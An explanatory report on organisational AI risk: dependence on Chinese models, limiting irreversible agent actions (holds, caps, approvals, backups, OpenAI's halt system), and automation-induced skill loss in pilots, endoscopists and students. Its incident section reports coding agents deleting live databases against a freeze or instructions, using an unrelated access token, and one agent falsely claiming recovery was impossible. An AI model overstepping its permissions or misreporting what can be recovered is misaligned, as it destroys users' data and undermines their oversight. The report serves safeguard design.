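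Removing the models from a whole economy could still take years, because nobody has a list of where they are. The coding company Anysphere built a model on top of one from China's Moonshot AI and sold it under its own name. The public found out only when an independent developer identified the original. The chairs want suppliers to provide an "AI bill of materials" that names the models inside a product. They also want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure.

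However, a company that has downloaded a model can keep using it if the developer changes its terms, so no Chinese supplier could withdraw it as OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing and had no commercial agreement with them. The committees accept that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China. In an earlier letter to DoorDash, they also acknowledged that these models can cost less and allow more customisation, according to the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026). In *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), the Chinese state newspaper Global Times quotes industry experts who called that inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for US companies and consumers.

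A downloaded copy protects a company against losing its supplier, but not against a flaw in the model or a ban by its own government. The company may also fall behind if it cannot get later versions, and according to the House report, some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. It makes sense for DoorDash to start testing an exit with the one model it thinks would take six months to replace.

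## Limiting automated actions that cannot be undone

Reinstalling an earlier version of a program doesn't restore a database the program deleted or recall an email it sent. This matters more as organisations start using **AI agents**, systems that carry out tasks by editing files, running commands, sending messages and making payments. An organisation first has to know which of an agent's actions are hard to reverse. It can then put its safeguards on those and let the agent work freely on the rest.

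### Three kinds of action

People can undo some actions exactly and can only compensate for others, for instance by refunding a customer. An **irreversible action** is one whose effects nobody can undo or fully compensate for.

| | Can undo exactly | Can only compensate | Can do neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Editing a private document that has a saved earlier version | Losing a report that staff can rewrite from their notes | Erasing the only copy of a year's records |
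| Payments | Queuing a payment that the bank has not yet sent | Charging a customer twice | Paying a fraudster who then withdraws the money |
| Messages | Writing a draft | Emailing staff the wrong meeting time | Sending a patient's diagnosis to a stranger |
| Medicine | Moving a scan down the queue, if someone moves it back at once | Cancelling a routine appointment | Removing a healthy organ |
| Machinery | Changing a temperature setting before the heater responds | Stopping a production line by mistake | Releasing a toxic gas |

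*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have a full record of that state, the person or agent undoing the action must have the authority to restore it, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. A log of every change may meet only the first condition.

Their scale has five levels. It adds one for actions that change nothing and another for actions that are hard to reverse without outside help, such as changes to access rights. They used it to rate 536 tools available to agents. By their draft ratings, 333 change nothing, and 115 of the other 203 are irreversible. The ratings are rough. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI's help, only 75 matched the draft, and nearly all the rest moved to a less reversible level.

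### How long an action stays reversible

A bank may have an hour to recall a payment before it passes the money on. After that, the sender depends on the recipient's cooperation, and eventually there may be no money left to return. A hospital can correct a wrong priority score in seconds, but that does little for a patient with a bleed who has already waited two hours because of the error.

Undoing a mistake also gets harder once other people have built on it. Waghmare and Sufi tested this by editing text files with an agent's tool, then making a second edit to represent a colleague's later work. Restoring the saved copy removed both edits. A method that merged the versions kept the colleague's work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When both edits changed the same line, the method left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

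### What a holding period catches and costs

A holding period delays an action so that somebody can cancel it. Suppose people take 8 hours on average to notice an agent's error, and this time follows an exponential distribution, which means that an error still unnoticed has the same chance of being noticed in each hour. The share noticed within t hours is then 1 − e^(−t/8). People would notice about 63% of errors during an 8-hour hold, 95% during a 24-hour hold and 99.8% during a 48-hour hold.

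Holding actions before they take effect also delays legitimate users. If the agent takes 1,000 actions a day and one is wrong, a 24-hour hold that catches 95% of errors delays 999 sound actions by a day each, or about 1,050 days of waiting for each error caught. If a day's wait costs a user $2, the hold is worthwhile only if stopping an error saves more than about $2,100. Extending the hold to 48 hours catches another 4.7% of errors, at a cost of roughly $42,000 for each additional error caught. A long hold therefore makes sense for large payments and mass deletions, but not for ordinary refunds.

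The formula also works only if people can notice the error during the hold. Nobody will complain about a wrong payment waiting in a queue, because it has not affected anyone yet, so someone has to check the queue. **Recoverable deletion** avoids this problem by removing the file from view at once while keeping a copy for a fixed time. Anyone who needs the file will soon notice that it is missing. Users hardly wait at all, but the organisation pays for storage and keeps data that somebody may have wanted deleted for privacy reasons.

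### Caps, previews, approvals, counter-steps and backups

A cap on spending or speed limits how much damage an agent can do before anyone notices. If an agent may delete 10 files an hour and people notice after 8 hours on average, it will typically have deleted about 80 files. But a legitimate clean-up of 10,000 files would take almost six weeks unless someone raised the cap. A cap on the number of actions also doesn't help if a single action can delete a whole database.

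A preview lists what an action will change before the action runs. Someone has to take the time to read it, and it is accurate only if the software has correct information about what exists. Requiring a second person's approval takes more staff time, and an agent working overnight may have to wait until morning.

Another safeguard is to log each step with a prepared counter-step. If an agent books a flight and a hotel but cannot get a car, the software cancels the hotel and then the flight. Somebody has to write and test every counter-step, and cancellations may carry fees. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that no counter-step can unsend an email, and that reversing one agent's work may require coordinating with other agents working at the same time.

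The last resort is a backup that the agent cannot reach, preferably in a separate account with its own password. Storing it costs money, and restoring it loses any work done since the last copy. With one backup a day, that is an average of 12 hours' worth of work.

### AI agents that deleted live data

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur who had declared a freeze on changes. When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent replied that rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and it worked, according to posts that LatestLY quotes. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that covered database changes. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit then began automatically separating test databases from live ones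 and added a planning-only mode for the agent. Anyone in Lemkin's position should check the documentation or ask the provider before accepting an agent's account of what can be recovered.

Alexey Grigorev, who runs online courses, described a second case in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. On 26 February 2026 he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud systems. Terraform keeps a file listing the existing systems, but Grigorev had left that file on an old computer, so Terraform began building everything again. He stopped it, told the agent to remove the duplicates, and then supplied the old file for comparison. The agent put that file into use and ran a command that deletes everything on the list. The command deleted the live course platform, with two and a half years of students' work, and the automatic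 backups.

Amazon, which hosted the platform, found a copy that was not visible in Grigorev's account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. Faster support added about 10% to Grigorev's cloud bill. Grigorev had put the new site on the course platform's setup, against Claude's advice, to save perhaps $5–10 a month. Grigorev now keeps backups outside Terraform's control, restores one every night to check that it works, and no longer lets agents run Terraform commands.

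The third case involved PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company's founder, Crane, describes how an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, hit a login problem in a test system on 24 April 2026. The agent tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at the hosting company Railway, using an access token (a kind of password for programs) from an unrelated file. PocketOS had created this token to manage web addresses, but the token gave full control of the account. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the live data along with the backups stored on the same volume.

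PocketOS's other backup was three months old. The next morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway later recovered the data. Abdelwahab, its head of solutions, explained in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company keeps separate disaster backups off site. Railway already held deletions made on its website for 48 hours, but it carried out requests from programs immediately. Railway (2026) has since extended the hold to those requests. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer, antjanlaban (2026), reported in *Postgress volume lost* having deleted the wrong volume through the same route, without mentioning an AI agent. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent and that the 48-hour hold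 covered only the website, so the company knew about the gap. The new hold is still weak over weekends, because one that starts on Friday evening ends on Sunday evening, before many offices reopen.

All three owners got their data back because the agent had not destroyed every copy. For Grigorev and Crane this was luck, since neither knew at first that another copy existed. Three publicised cases are weak evidence of how often such data is lost for good.

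### Research on undo for agents

*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's memory from its effects on the outside world. Software can always roll back the memory by deleting recent text, but it can reverse only some of the outside effects. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information over long periods, found that rollback was the rarest capability among the systems it covers, and that rollback of outside effects was even rarer.

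If a payment goes through but the confirmation is lost, an agent that tries again charges the customer twice. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 12 tasks, running each trial once normally and once with a lost confirmation. Agents completed 83.5% of the 2,880 normal runs. Among the tasks they could do normally, they recovered from the lost confirmation only 46.7% of the time. Agents that simply retried duplicated an action in 53% of trials.

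One remedy is to give each request a unique code so that the receiving system ignores repeats. In the three tasks where the receiving system supported these codes, agents always recovered and never duplicated anything, but across all 12 tasks duplicates fell only to 45%. The main test used two small open models, but Sah and colleagues found the same gap between competence and recovery in newer commercial models.

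*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) handles actions according to how reversible they are. An AI travel agent using the system books the flight, hotel and car immediately, because it can cancel them, but the system holds the confirmation email until every booking has succeeded. The researchers tested Atomix on simulated shop customer-service tasks while making 30% of the agent's tool calls fail, far more than normal. The agent completed 17 of 30 tasks (57%) without leaving unwanted effects behind. A method that returned to a saved checkpoint completed 16 (53%), and six other methods completed 0–7%. Returning to a checkpoint cannot recall a sent email, though. In a separate test, Atomix blocked all 500 emails that should not have gone out and released all 500 that should.

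That result depends on someone correctly labelling emails as irreversible. *Cordon* (2026) also checks an agent's changes before making them permanent, while *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) looks for a call that reverses each action.

Other researchers have tried to measure reversibility without labelling every action by hand. Waghmare and Sufi cite a penalty based on **relative reachability**, which compares the situations an agent could still reach after acting with those it could have reached by doing nothing. If the agent could reach ten situations by doing nothing but only six of them after an action, the action has closed off 40%, and training penalises the agent accordingly. This works in a small simulated world, but nobody can list every situation a hospital might be in. Another approach is to train the agent to return to its starting point and keep it out of places it cannot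 reliably leave. A more recent system, POLAR, searches for steps that would reverse a proposed action and rejects the action if its reversibility score is too low.

### When approval becomes a habit

People who approve hundreds of sound requests may stop reading them. If an approver sees 200 requests a day and one in 1,000 is wrong, a bad one arrives about every five working days. As Bainbridge pointed out, people cannot stay vigilant for long when almost nothing happens. Grigorev saw the agent's message that it would run the deletion command and let the agent continue because the explanation looked logical.

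Waghmare and Sufi estimated the burden of approval requests by replaying 2,158 recorded agent runs under their rules. The 1,209 harmless runs would have triggered 1,904 requests. Of the 770 harmless runs that had succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request. Requiring approval only for the most serious actions cut the requests to 1,087, but it would have stopped just 9 of 29 harmful actions by hijacked agents, compared with all 29 under the stricter rules. Much of that difference depends on treating visits to web pages as possible leaks. Saving a copy before file changes removed only one of the 1,904 requests, because few of the recorded actions qualified.

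An organisation can still make approval more useful. Approvers should see the consequence of an action, such as "delete the live course database and all its backups", instead of a line of code. The approver should preferably be someone who isn't waiting for the job to finish. Managers can also test approvers by planting requests that contain errors but would do no harm if approved. If an approver stops only 12 of 20 planted errors, the organisation should assume that many real ones get through.

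Crane argues that written instructions to the model cannot be the only protection, because the PocketOS agent had instructions against destructive commands and ran one anyway. Requiring approval is also not enough on its own if the agent can find a way around it. Giving the agent a token that cannot delete live data prevents it from using that token to do so, whether or not it follows instructions or seeks approval.

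### Stopping an agent halfway through a task

An order to halt an AI model limits damage only if it arrives in time. In November 2026, OpenAI described a central system for stopping AI models across its research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system stops a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, a separate monitoring system sends it the job's identity, and the computers running the model refuse that job's next request. The delay arises because those computers briefly store permissions instead of checking them each time. OpenAI is trying to make the halt immediate.

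Safeguards for irreversible actions have to come before the action. Stopping an agent in 35 seconds is fast by human standards, but the PocketOS deletion took nine. An agent that acts every two seconds could take 17 more actions before it stopped. Halting the model also doesn't cancel commands it has already sent, so a cloud provider might go on deleting files after the agent has stopped.

Control Room also blocks all the jobs it covers if it breaks down or someone tampers with it. That is sensible for research, which can wait. If a hospital used the same design for an agent that books urgent appointments, a fault in the control system would stop the bookings, so staff would need a fallback ready.

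Stopping a task partway can leave things worse than finishing it or never starting. Cancelling Terraform's unwanted rebuild left Grigorev with some duplicates, and the agent deleted the live platform while clearing them up. Or suppose a hospital's agent is moving 1,000 appointments to a new system, deleting each from the old one as it goes. If someone halts it after 400, receptionists have to search two systems, and any appointment the agent had deleted but not yet copied is in neither.

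The hospital can avoid this by having the agent copy all 1,000 appointments and staff check the copies before anyone deletes the originals. If the process halts before the deletion, no appointments are lost, and a log shows where to resume. Machinery also needs safe stopping points. For example, a crane carrying a load over people should move it clear and lower it before switching off, so its designers have to provide an orderly stop as well as an emergency one.

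## What automation does to human skill

A manual fallback needs people who can still do the work. If staff do badly when an organisation switches off its AI, the remedy depends on the reason. Suppose a hospital switches off its scan-sorting software and the person on duty places several scans showing bleeds too low in the queue. That person may be having a poor first day without the software and will be back to normal within the week. They may have lost the skill and will keep making errors until they have practised. Or they may have joined after the software arrived and never learned to sort scans, in which case the hospital must train them from scratch.

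In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) defines K₀ as how well someone does a task unaided before a period of AI use, and K₁ as how well they do it unaided afterwards. If they have lost skill, K₁ is lower than K₀. If AI has kept them from learning, K₁ may equal or exceed K₀ but is lower than it would have been without AI. Detecting this requires a comparison with similar people who worked without AI. Another unaided test some weeks later is needed to distinguish a lost skill from a poor first day without AI.

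None of the studies below of experienced pilots and doctors combines an earlier test, a comparison group that never used the automation, and a later retest, so each can rule out only some of the possible explanations for its results.

### Pilots without their automation

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, mostly in highly automated aircraft. A copilot working for the researchers carried out each pilot's orders but gave no advice.

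The 16 pilots could still handle the aircraft. When they flew an arrival without the autopilot or the display that shows which way to steer, they left the assigned course once in 48 assignments and strayed more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude five times in 48. With the autopilot on, the figures were zero and one. Only two pilots said they practised flying this way. They had more trouble in the busy minutes after abandoning a landing, when the group missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the two hand-flown set-ups.

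Casner and colleagues also took away the computer that stores the route and shows the aircraft on a map, so the pilots had to navigate by radio beacons, which all had learned to do in training but none still practised. Fifteen tuned the beacon correctly and 15 flew to it. Seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Four failed to descend to an altitude they had read aloud from their own chart. Only one pilot made no significant error. The pilots remembered how to work the equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what came next.

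The researchers then made instruments fail, having secretly disabled the automatic warnings. The table shows how many of the 16 pilots did each thing.

| | Altimeter lagged | Heading indicator was wrong | All airspeed readings were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Left the assigned altitude or heading, or set off the stall warning | 12 | 6 | 15 |
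| Worked out the cause | 13 | 9 | 15 |

Almost all the pilots noticed the failures, but many kept following the faulty instrument. All five pilots who did not check another altimeter went off altitude. When the stall warning first indicated that the aircraft was flying too slowly for its wings to hold it up, fourteen pilots lowered the nose, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots set off the warning four times or more. The test was hard because no instrument in the cockpit showed the true airspeed, and a pilot in full practice might also have set off the warning once.

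About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. With the navigation computer on, 20% of their thoughts had nothing to do with the flight, compared with 5% when they navigated themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who follow what the automation is doing keep their skills better. But with 16 pilots, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. People who are easily distracted might also navigate badly whether or not they had spent years using automation.

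Nobody had tested these pilots before, so the results show only what experienced volunteers could not do on the day. Loss of skill is a likely explanation for the navigation errors, since all 16 had once trained in navigation. It explains their trouble with instrument failures less convincingly. Three of the pilots said they had never had much training in interpreting puzzling readings, and those who practised such failures in refresher courses did no better than the rest, possibly because the courses cover only a few familiar failures.

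Studies that measure hand control more finely also find that it suffers. In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues recorded how far 57 pilots strayed from the ideal path during a manual landing. The airline scheduled nearly all of them to take part, which avoids the risk that only confident pilots volunteer. The 27 long-haul captains averaged about 15,000 flying hours but only 3.4 landings in the previous 30 days. The 30 short-haul first officers averaged about 3,400 hours and 16.6 recent landings. Seven captains (25.9%) and two first officers (6.7%) went outside the limits for a licence test, and the captains' typical deviation was more than twice as large.

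The captains were also 20 years older on average and flew a much heavier aircraft. Their latest simulator sessions had concentrated on decisions, while those of the first officers had included hand flying. Any of these differences could have contributed. To separate the effect of rank from that of long-haul or short-haul work, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, tested 126 randomly selected pilots in four groups. Long-haul pilots flew less accurately, and the type of route was the strongest predictor of performance. Recent practice mattered more than total experience or the time since flight school. Long-haul and short-haul pilots may still differ in other ways, such as the aircraft they fly, but the result suggests that pilots who have learned to fly by hand can get worse at it.

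The two sets of results are compatible. Casner and colleagues counted an error only when a pilot was more than 10 knots or 300 feet out, so they would have missed a slight loss of smoothness. Pilots may not notice such a loss themselves. Haslbeck and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which pilots rated their own hand flying more highly than their simulator results justified. An organisation that asks its staff whether they could manage without the AI may get an equally optimistic answer.

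### Two colonoscopy studies that disagree

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen while the doctor looks. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI-assisted colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used the AI on some days but not others. The researchers compared 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas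 in about 184 of the 648 later patients, but they found them in 145. All 19 doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The fall is unlikely to be chance, but it may be due to **confounding**, meaning that something other than the AI changed at the same time and caused it. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the three months after the AI arrived, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the three months before. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors may have been more rushed. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, and they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come.

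The detection rate in examinations with AI was 25.3%, which is also lower than the rate before the centres had AI, though that difference could be due to chance. Different patients or a heavier workload would lower the rates both with and without AI, but so would a loss of skill that outweighed the software's help. Detection rates also fell most at the two centres where they had been highest, as one would expect if part of those centres' earlier success had been luck. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

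Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against blaming AI alone in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, accepted the result but questioned what it meant. They suggested that doctors who rely on software to spot growths may put more effort into other parts of the examination, such as checking folds where growths can hide. They argued that this becomes unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the AI is off or wrong, and recommended recording performance with and without AI separately. Replying to this letter and others, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori wrote that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, and called for trials to find out whether the effect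 was real.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) found no such loss at a hospital in Japan. The hospital put AI in half of its examination rooms from 2021 to 2023, and the same doctors worked with and without it. The researchers paired patients from the two kinds of room who had similar recorded characteristics, which left 4,712 examinations by 53 doctors (*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*, 2026). For each doctor, they kept a running total that showed whether detection was getting better or worse. In examinations without AI, doctors who had started with a detection rate of at least 25% kept improving, and the others stayed about the same.

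An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this the first robust evidence that long-term use does not erode doctors' skills. It also noted that the study covered a single hospital and that some of the researchers had developed the software. However, it wrongly described the loss in the Polish study as occurring mainly among less experienced doctors.

Over three years, doctors can improve for reasons unrelated to AI. If a doctor gained four percentage points from experience and lost two from relying on the software, the measured result would be a gain of two. The Japanese study had no group of doctors who never used AI, so it cannot separate the two effects.

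Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed another problem in the Japanese data. The share of patients found to have invasive cancer was more than twice as high in the rooms without AI. Henry and East suggested that the software might distract doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. Okumura answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that the cancers averaged about two centimetres across, so doctors would hardly need software to see them. Okumura thought the patients probably differed in ways the researchers had not measured. If so, the pairing had not made the two groups alike, which also weakens the evidence about skill.

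### A later trial in Norway

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The 2026 study used a slightly different measure, the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

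| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more growths while using the AI. Neither group's results changed significantly between the periods before and after AI use. This is reassuring, but the trial was too small to rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows for a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large in percentage points as the fall in Poland. Three of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations each after the AI was removed. The measure used would also not have detected a decline in spotting the smallest growths.

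Pedersen and colleagues explain the disagreement with the Polish results by the timing of the tests. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others. If they had got into the habit of waiting for the software to mark a spot, they would have done worse on the days without it. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether and had time to recover. On this account, the Polish doctors still had the skill, even though they performed worse on days without AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite two experiments that fit this explanation. In one, doctors' eyes moved less while the AI was on, and in the other, people reading breast scans did worse when they expected AI support.

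However, the Japanese doctors also alternated between working with and without AI, and their results did not decline. Habit may explain the decline in Poland, but it cannot be a general rule unless something in Japan offset it. Taking the three studies together, a temporary effect is plausible and a lasting one is unproven. Even a temporary effect matters to a hospital planning its fallback, because outages usually come without warning and patients need good results on the first day.

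### Working without a chatbot after using one

Generative AI, which writes text and code, can take over far more of a task than software that marks spots on a screen. Most experiments on the effects of this last less than an hour, so they provide more evidence on immediate performance and learning than on the loss of existing skills.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave US adults fraction problems. A randomly chosen group had an AI assistant that had been given the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had used the assistant solved 57% of these problems, while people who had worked alone solved 74% and skipped fewer.

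Part of that gap came from how the researchers selected participants. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with an AI assistant could pass this test by copying its answers. In a second experiment, with 585 people in the final sample, they tested everyone beforehand without AI. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, with people who had used AI solving 71% of the problems and those who had not solving 77%. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

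People don't forget fractions in 15 minutes, so this is a clear case of worse performance on the day. Liu and colleagues think the people who used the AI had come to expect immediate answers. Alternatively, the others may have been warmed up, because they had just solved 11 problems by themselves. People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers did worst, solving 65% of the problems afterwards, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. But people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints may have been more motivated in the first place.

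*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles. Participants who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 puzzle items a minute without it, 11% fewer than the 3.86 solved by those who had not asked. The researchers randomly varied the cost of getting help, but participants decided whether to ask, so the gap may partly reflect existing differences between the two groups.

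In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested learning by asking 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used before. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

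These programmers had no knowledge of Trio to lose, and most had at least seven years' experience and could presumably still program as well as before. But they learned less from the work, probably because they met fewer errors that they had to solve themselves. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, the ability a programmer would need most if the AI's code stopped working and the AI was unavailable.

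Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of every session and grouped the AI users by how they had worked. Average quiz scores ranged from 65% to 86% across the groups that asked for explanations or thought about the concepts themselves, and from 24% to 39% across the groups that left most of the writing or debugging to the AI. Each group had only a handful of people, and the participants again chose their own way of working.

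A randomised trial by Bastani and colleagues, which Fan describes, provides stronger evidence that the form of help matters. About a thousand high-school students practised mathematics. Those with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better in practice than students without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam taken unaided. A version of the chatbot that gave hints instead of solutions improved practice scores by 127%, and its users showed no detectable loss in the exam. The researchers assigned the versions at random, so the students' motivation cannot explain the difference between the groups.

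Some effects last longer than a session. Fan also cites an experiment with 120 people in which those who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. The evidence on writing is less discouraging. In an experiment with 117 people, ChatGPT improved participants' essays but made no detectable difference to what they learned, so the better essays were not evidence that the participants had become better writers.

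AI can also help people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that students who could use AI while studying scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test taken without it, enough to move an average student to about the 61st percentile. Some of the gain remained a week later. Students with AI access were more likely to break the rules during the first test, but excluding rule-breakers still left a gain of 0.15 to 0.27 standard deviations, depending on how the researchers identified them. Fan reports that the students who had the AI explain concepts gained most, while those who had it write text for them lost their advantage when they could no longer use it.

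The results are similarly mixed outside short experiments. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) tracks 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for competitive programmers, from 2018 to 2025. Practice that looked AI-assisted was associated with slower improvement for most users, but not for those on the rosters of elite contests. In medicine, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies. They studied only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could have produced the result.

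### Which skills fade first

Diagnosis, planning and keeping track of a situation appear to deteriorate more easily than practised movements. The best direct evidence is still the 747 simulator study, because the same pilots did both kinds of task. They flew reasonably well by hand but got lost and followed faulty instruments. An older experiment found the same pattern in pilots who had stopped flying altogether. The German long-haul pilots' movements became less precise, but most could still land within the limits.

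The 747 pilots had neglected one skill more than the other. Eleven of the 16 sometimes switched off the autopilot to practise flying by hand, though usually with the steering display still on, while none practised navigating by beacons. The navigation tasks may also have been harder. Practice and difficulty could therefore explain some of the difference that Casner and colleagues attribute to the kind of skill. The programmers' weakness at finding faults is consistent with the pilots' results, but it involves something the programmers had never learned.

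If the pattern holds, sorting the scan queue is more vulnerable to skill loss than flying a plane, because it is almost entirely judgement. Staff will probably remember for years how to move a scan up the list. Long before they forget that, they may stop noticing when a request form for a "mild headache" also mentions blood-thinning drugs, which make a bleed more likely.

There is least evidence about the situation many organisations are now entering, in which experienced staff hand whole tasks to AI for years. The Polish doctors had used AI for about three months, and the generative AI experiments mostly tested students or people learning something new. Doctors using colonoscopy software still steer the camera and look at every image, so they keep practising. A programmer who gives an entire job to an AI agent may get almost no practice, so the colonoscopy results could understate the loss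 of skill. Fan points out that the largest datasets on AI use, with millions of conversations, do not record whether anyone can do the work afterwards. They therefore can't show whether AI is eroding skills across the workforce.

A hospital can avoid part of this uncertainty by testing its staff before the software arrives. Suppose they sort 5% of urgent scans wrongly and the hospital wants to know if that rises to 10%. For an 80% chance of detecting the change, it needs about 430 urgent cases before and 430 after. At two urgent cases a day, collecting them from live work would take seven months each time. Sorting stored scans with known answers is quicker. At three minutes each, 430 cases take about 22 hours, or just over two hours each for ten people. The result would describe only the team as a whole, since 43 cases per person are too few to show who has got worse. If the hospital first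 tests staff after the software is in use, it may find that they make too many errors, but it won't be able to tell whether they were ever better.

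## How often fallback skills must be practised

A hospital that has tested how well its staff sort scans unaided still has to decide how often they should practise. Unnecessary practice wastes working hours, but staff who practise too rarely will make too many errors on the first night of an outage. Psychologists have studied **skill decay**, the loss of a learned ability without practice, since the early twentieth century, but many of their experiments lasted only days or weeks. Hospital staff may go a year or more without needing a fallback skill.

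### What forgetting curves measure

A forgetting curve shows how performance changes with the time since people last practised. Researchers train a group, test it, leave it without practice and test it again. The first attempt after the gap is the most informative, because people start relearning a task as soon as they try it, and it also matters most in a sudden outage.

The best-known summary of this research, *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998), combined 178 results from about 50 articles. It measured losses in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's scores vary. Someone who was average at the end of training and then loses one standard deviation drops to about the 16th percentile of the trained group.

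| Time without practice | Average loss (standard deviations) | Number of results |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a day | None | 3 |
| 1–7 days | 1.01 | 89 |
| 8–14 days | 1.52 | 13 |
| 15–28 days | 0.93 | 19 |
| 29–90 days | 0.65 | 33 |
| 91–180 days | 1.39 | 7 |
| 181–365 days | 1.03 | 11 |
| More than a year | 1.27 | 3 |

The losses go up and down because each row combines different studies of different tasks. The table shows that unused skills fade substantially, but a manager cannot use it to predict when a particular skill will fall below standard. Arthur and colleagues also describe the loss after a year as 1.4 standard deviations, which means that the average person did worse than about 92% of people had done at the end of training. Their statement that the average person was then performing at "less than 92%" of their earlier level makes the loss sound small.

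Accuracy fell by 1.00 standard deviations on average and speed by only 0.32, so a hospital that times its staff but doesn't check their decisions could miss most of the decline. Performance also declined more on tasks that depend on thinking and deciding than on physical ones (1.15 against 0.75), which is consistent with the 747 pilots' results.

Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, analysed a larger set of 457 sources, limited to skills that involve movement. Accuracy fell by about 0.08 standard deviations for each month without regular use, and speed by 0.06. According to the published version, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), people lost half of their training gains after about 6.5 months for accuracy and 13 months for speed. Occasional use slowed the loss of accuracy, and skill at real tasks faded more slowly than skill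 at laboratory ones. But only 14 of the 493 gaps in regular use that Tatel examined were longer than a year.

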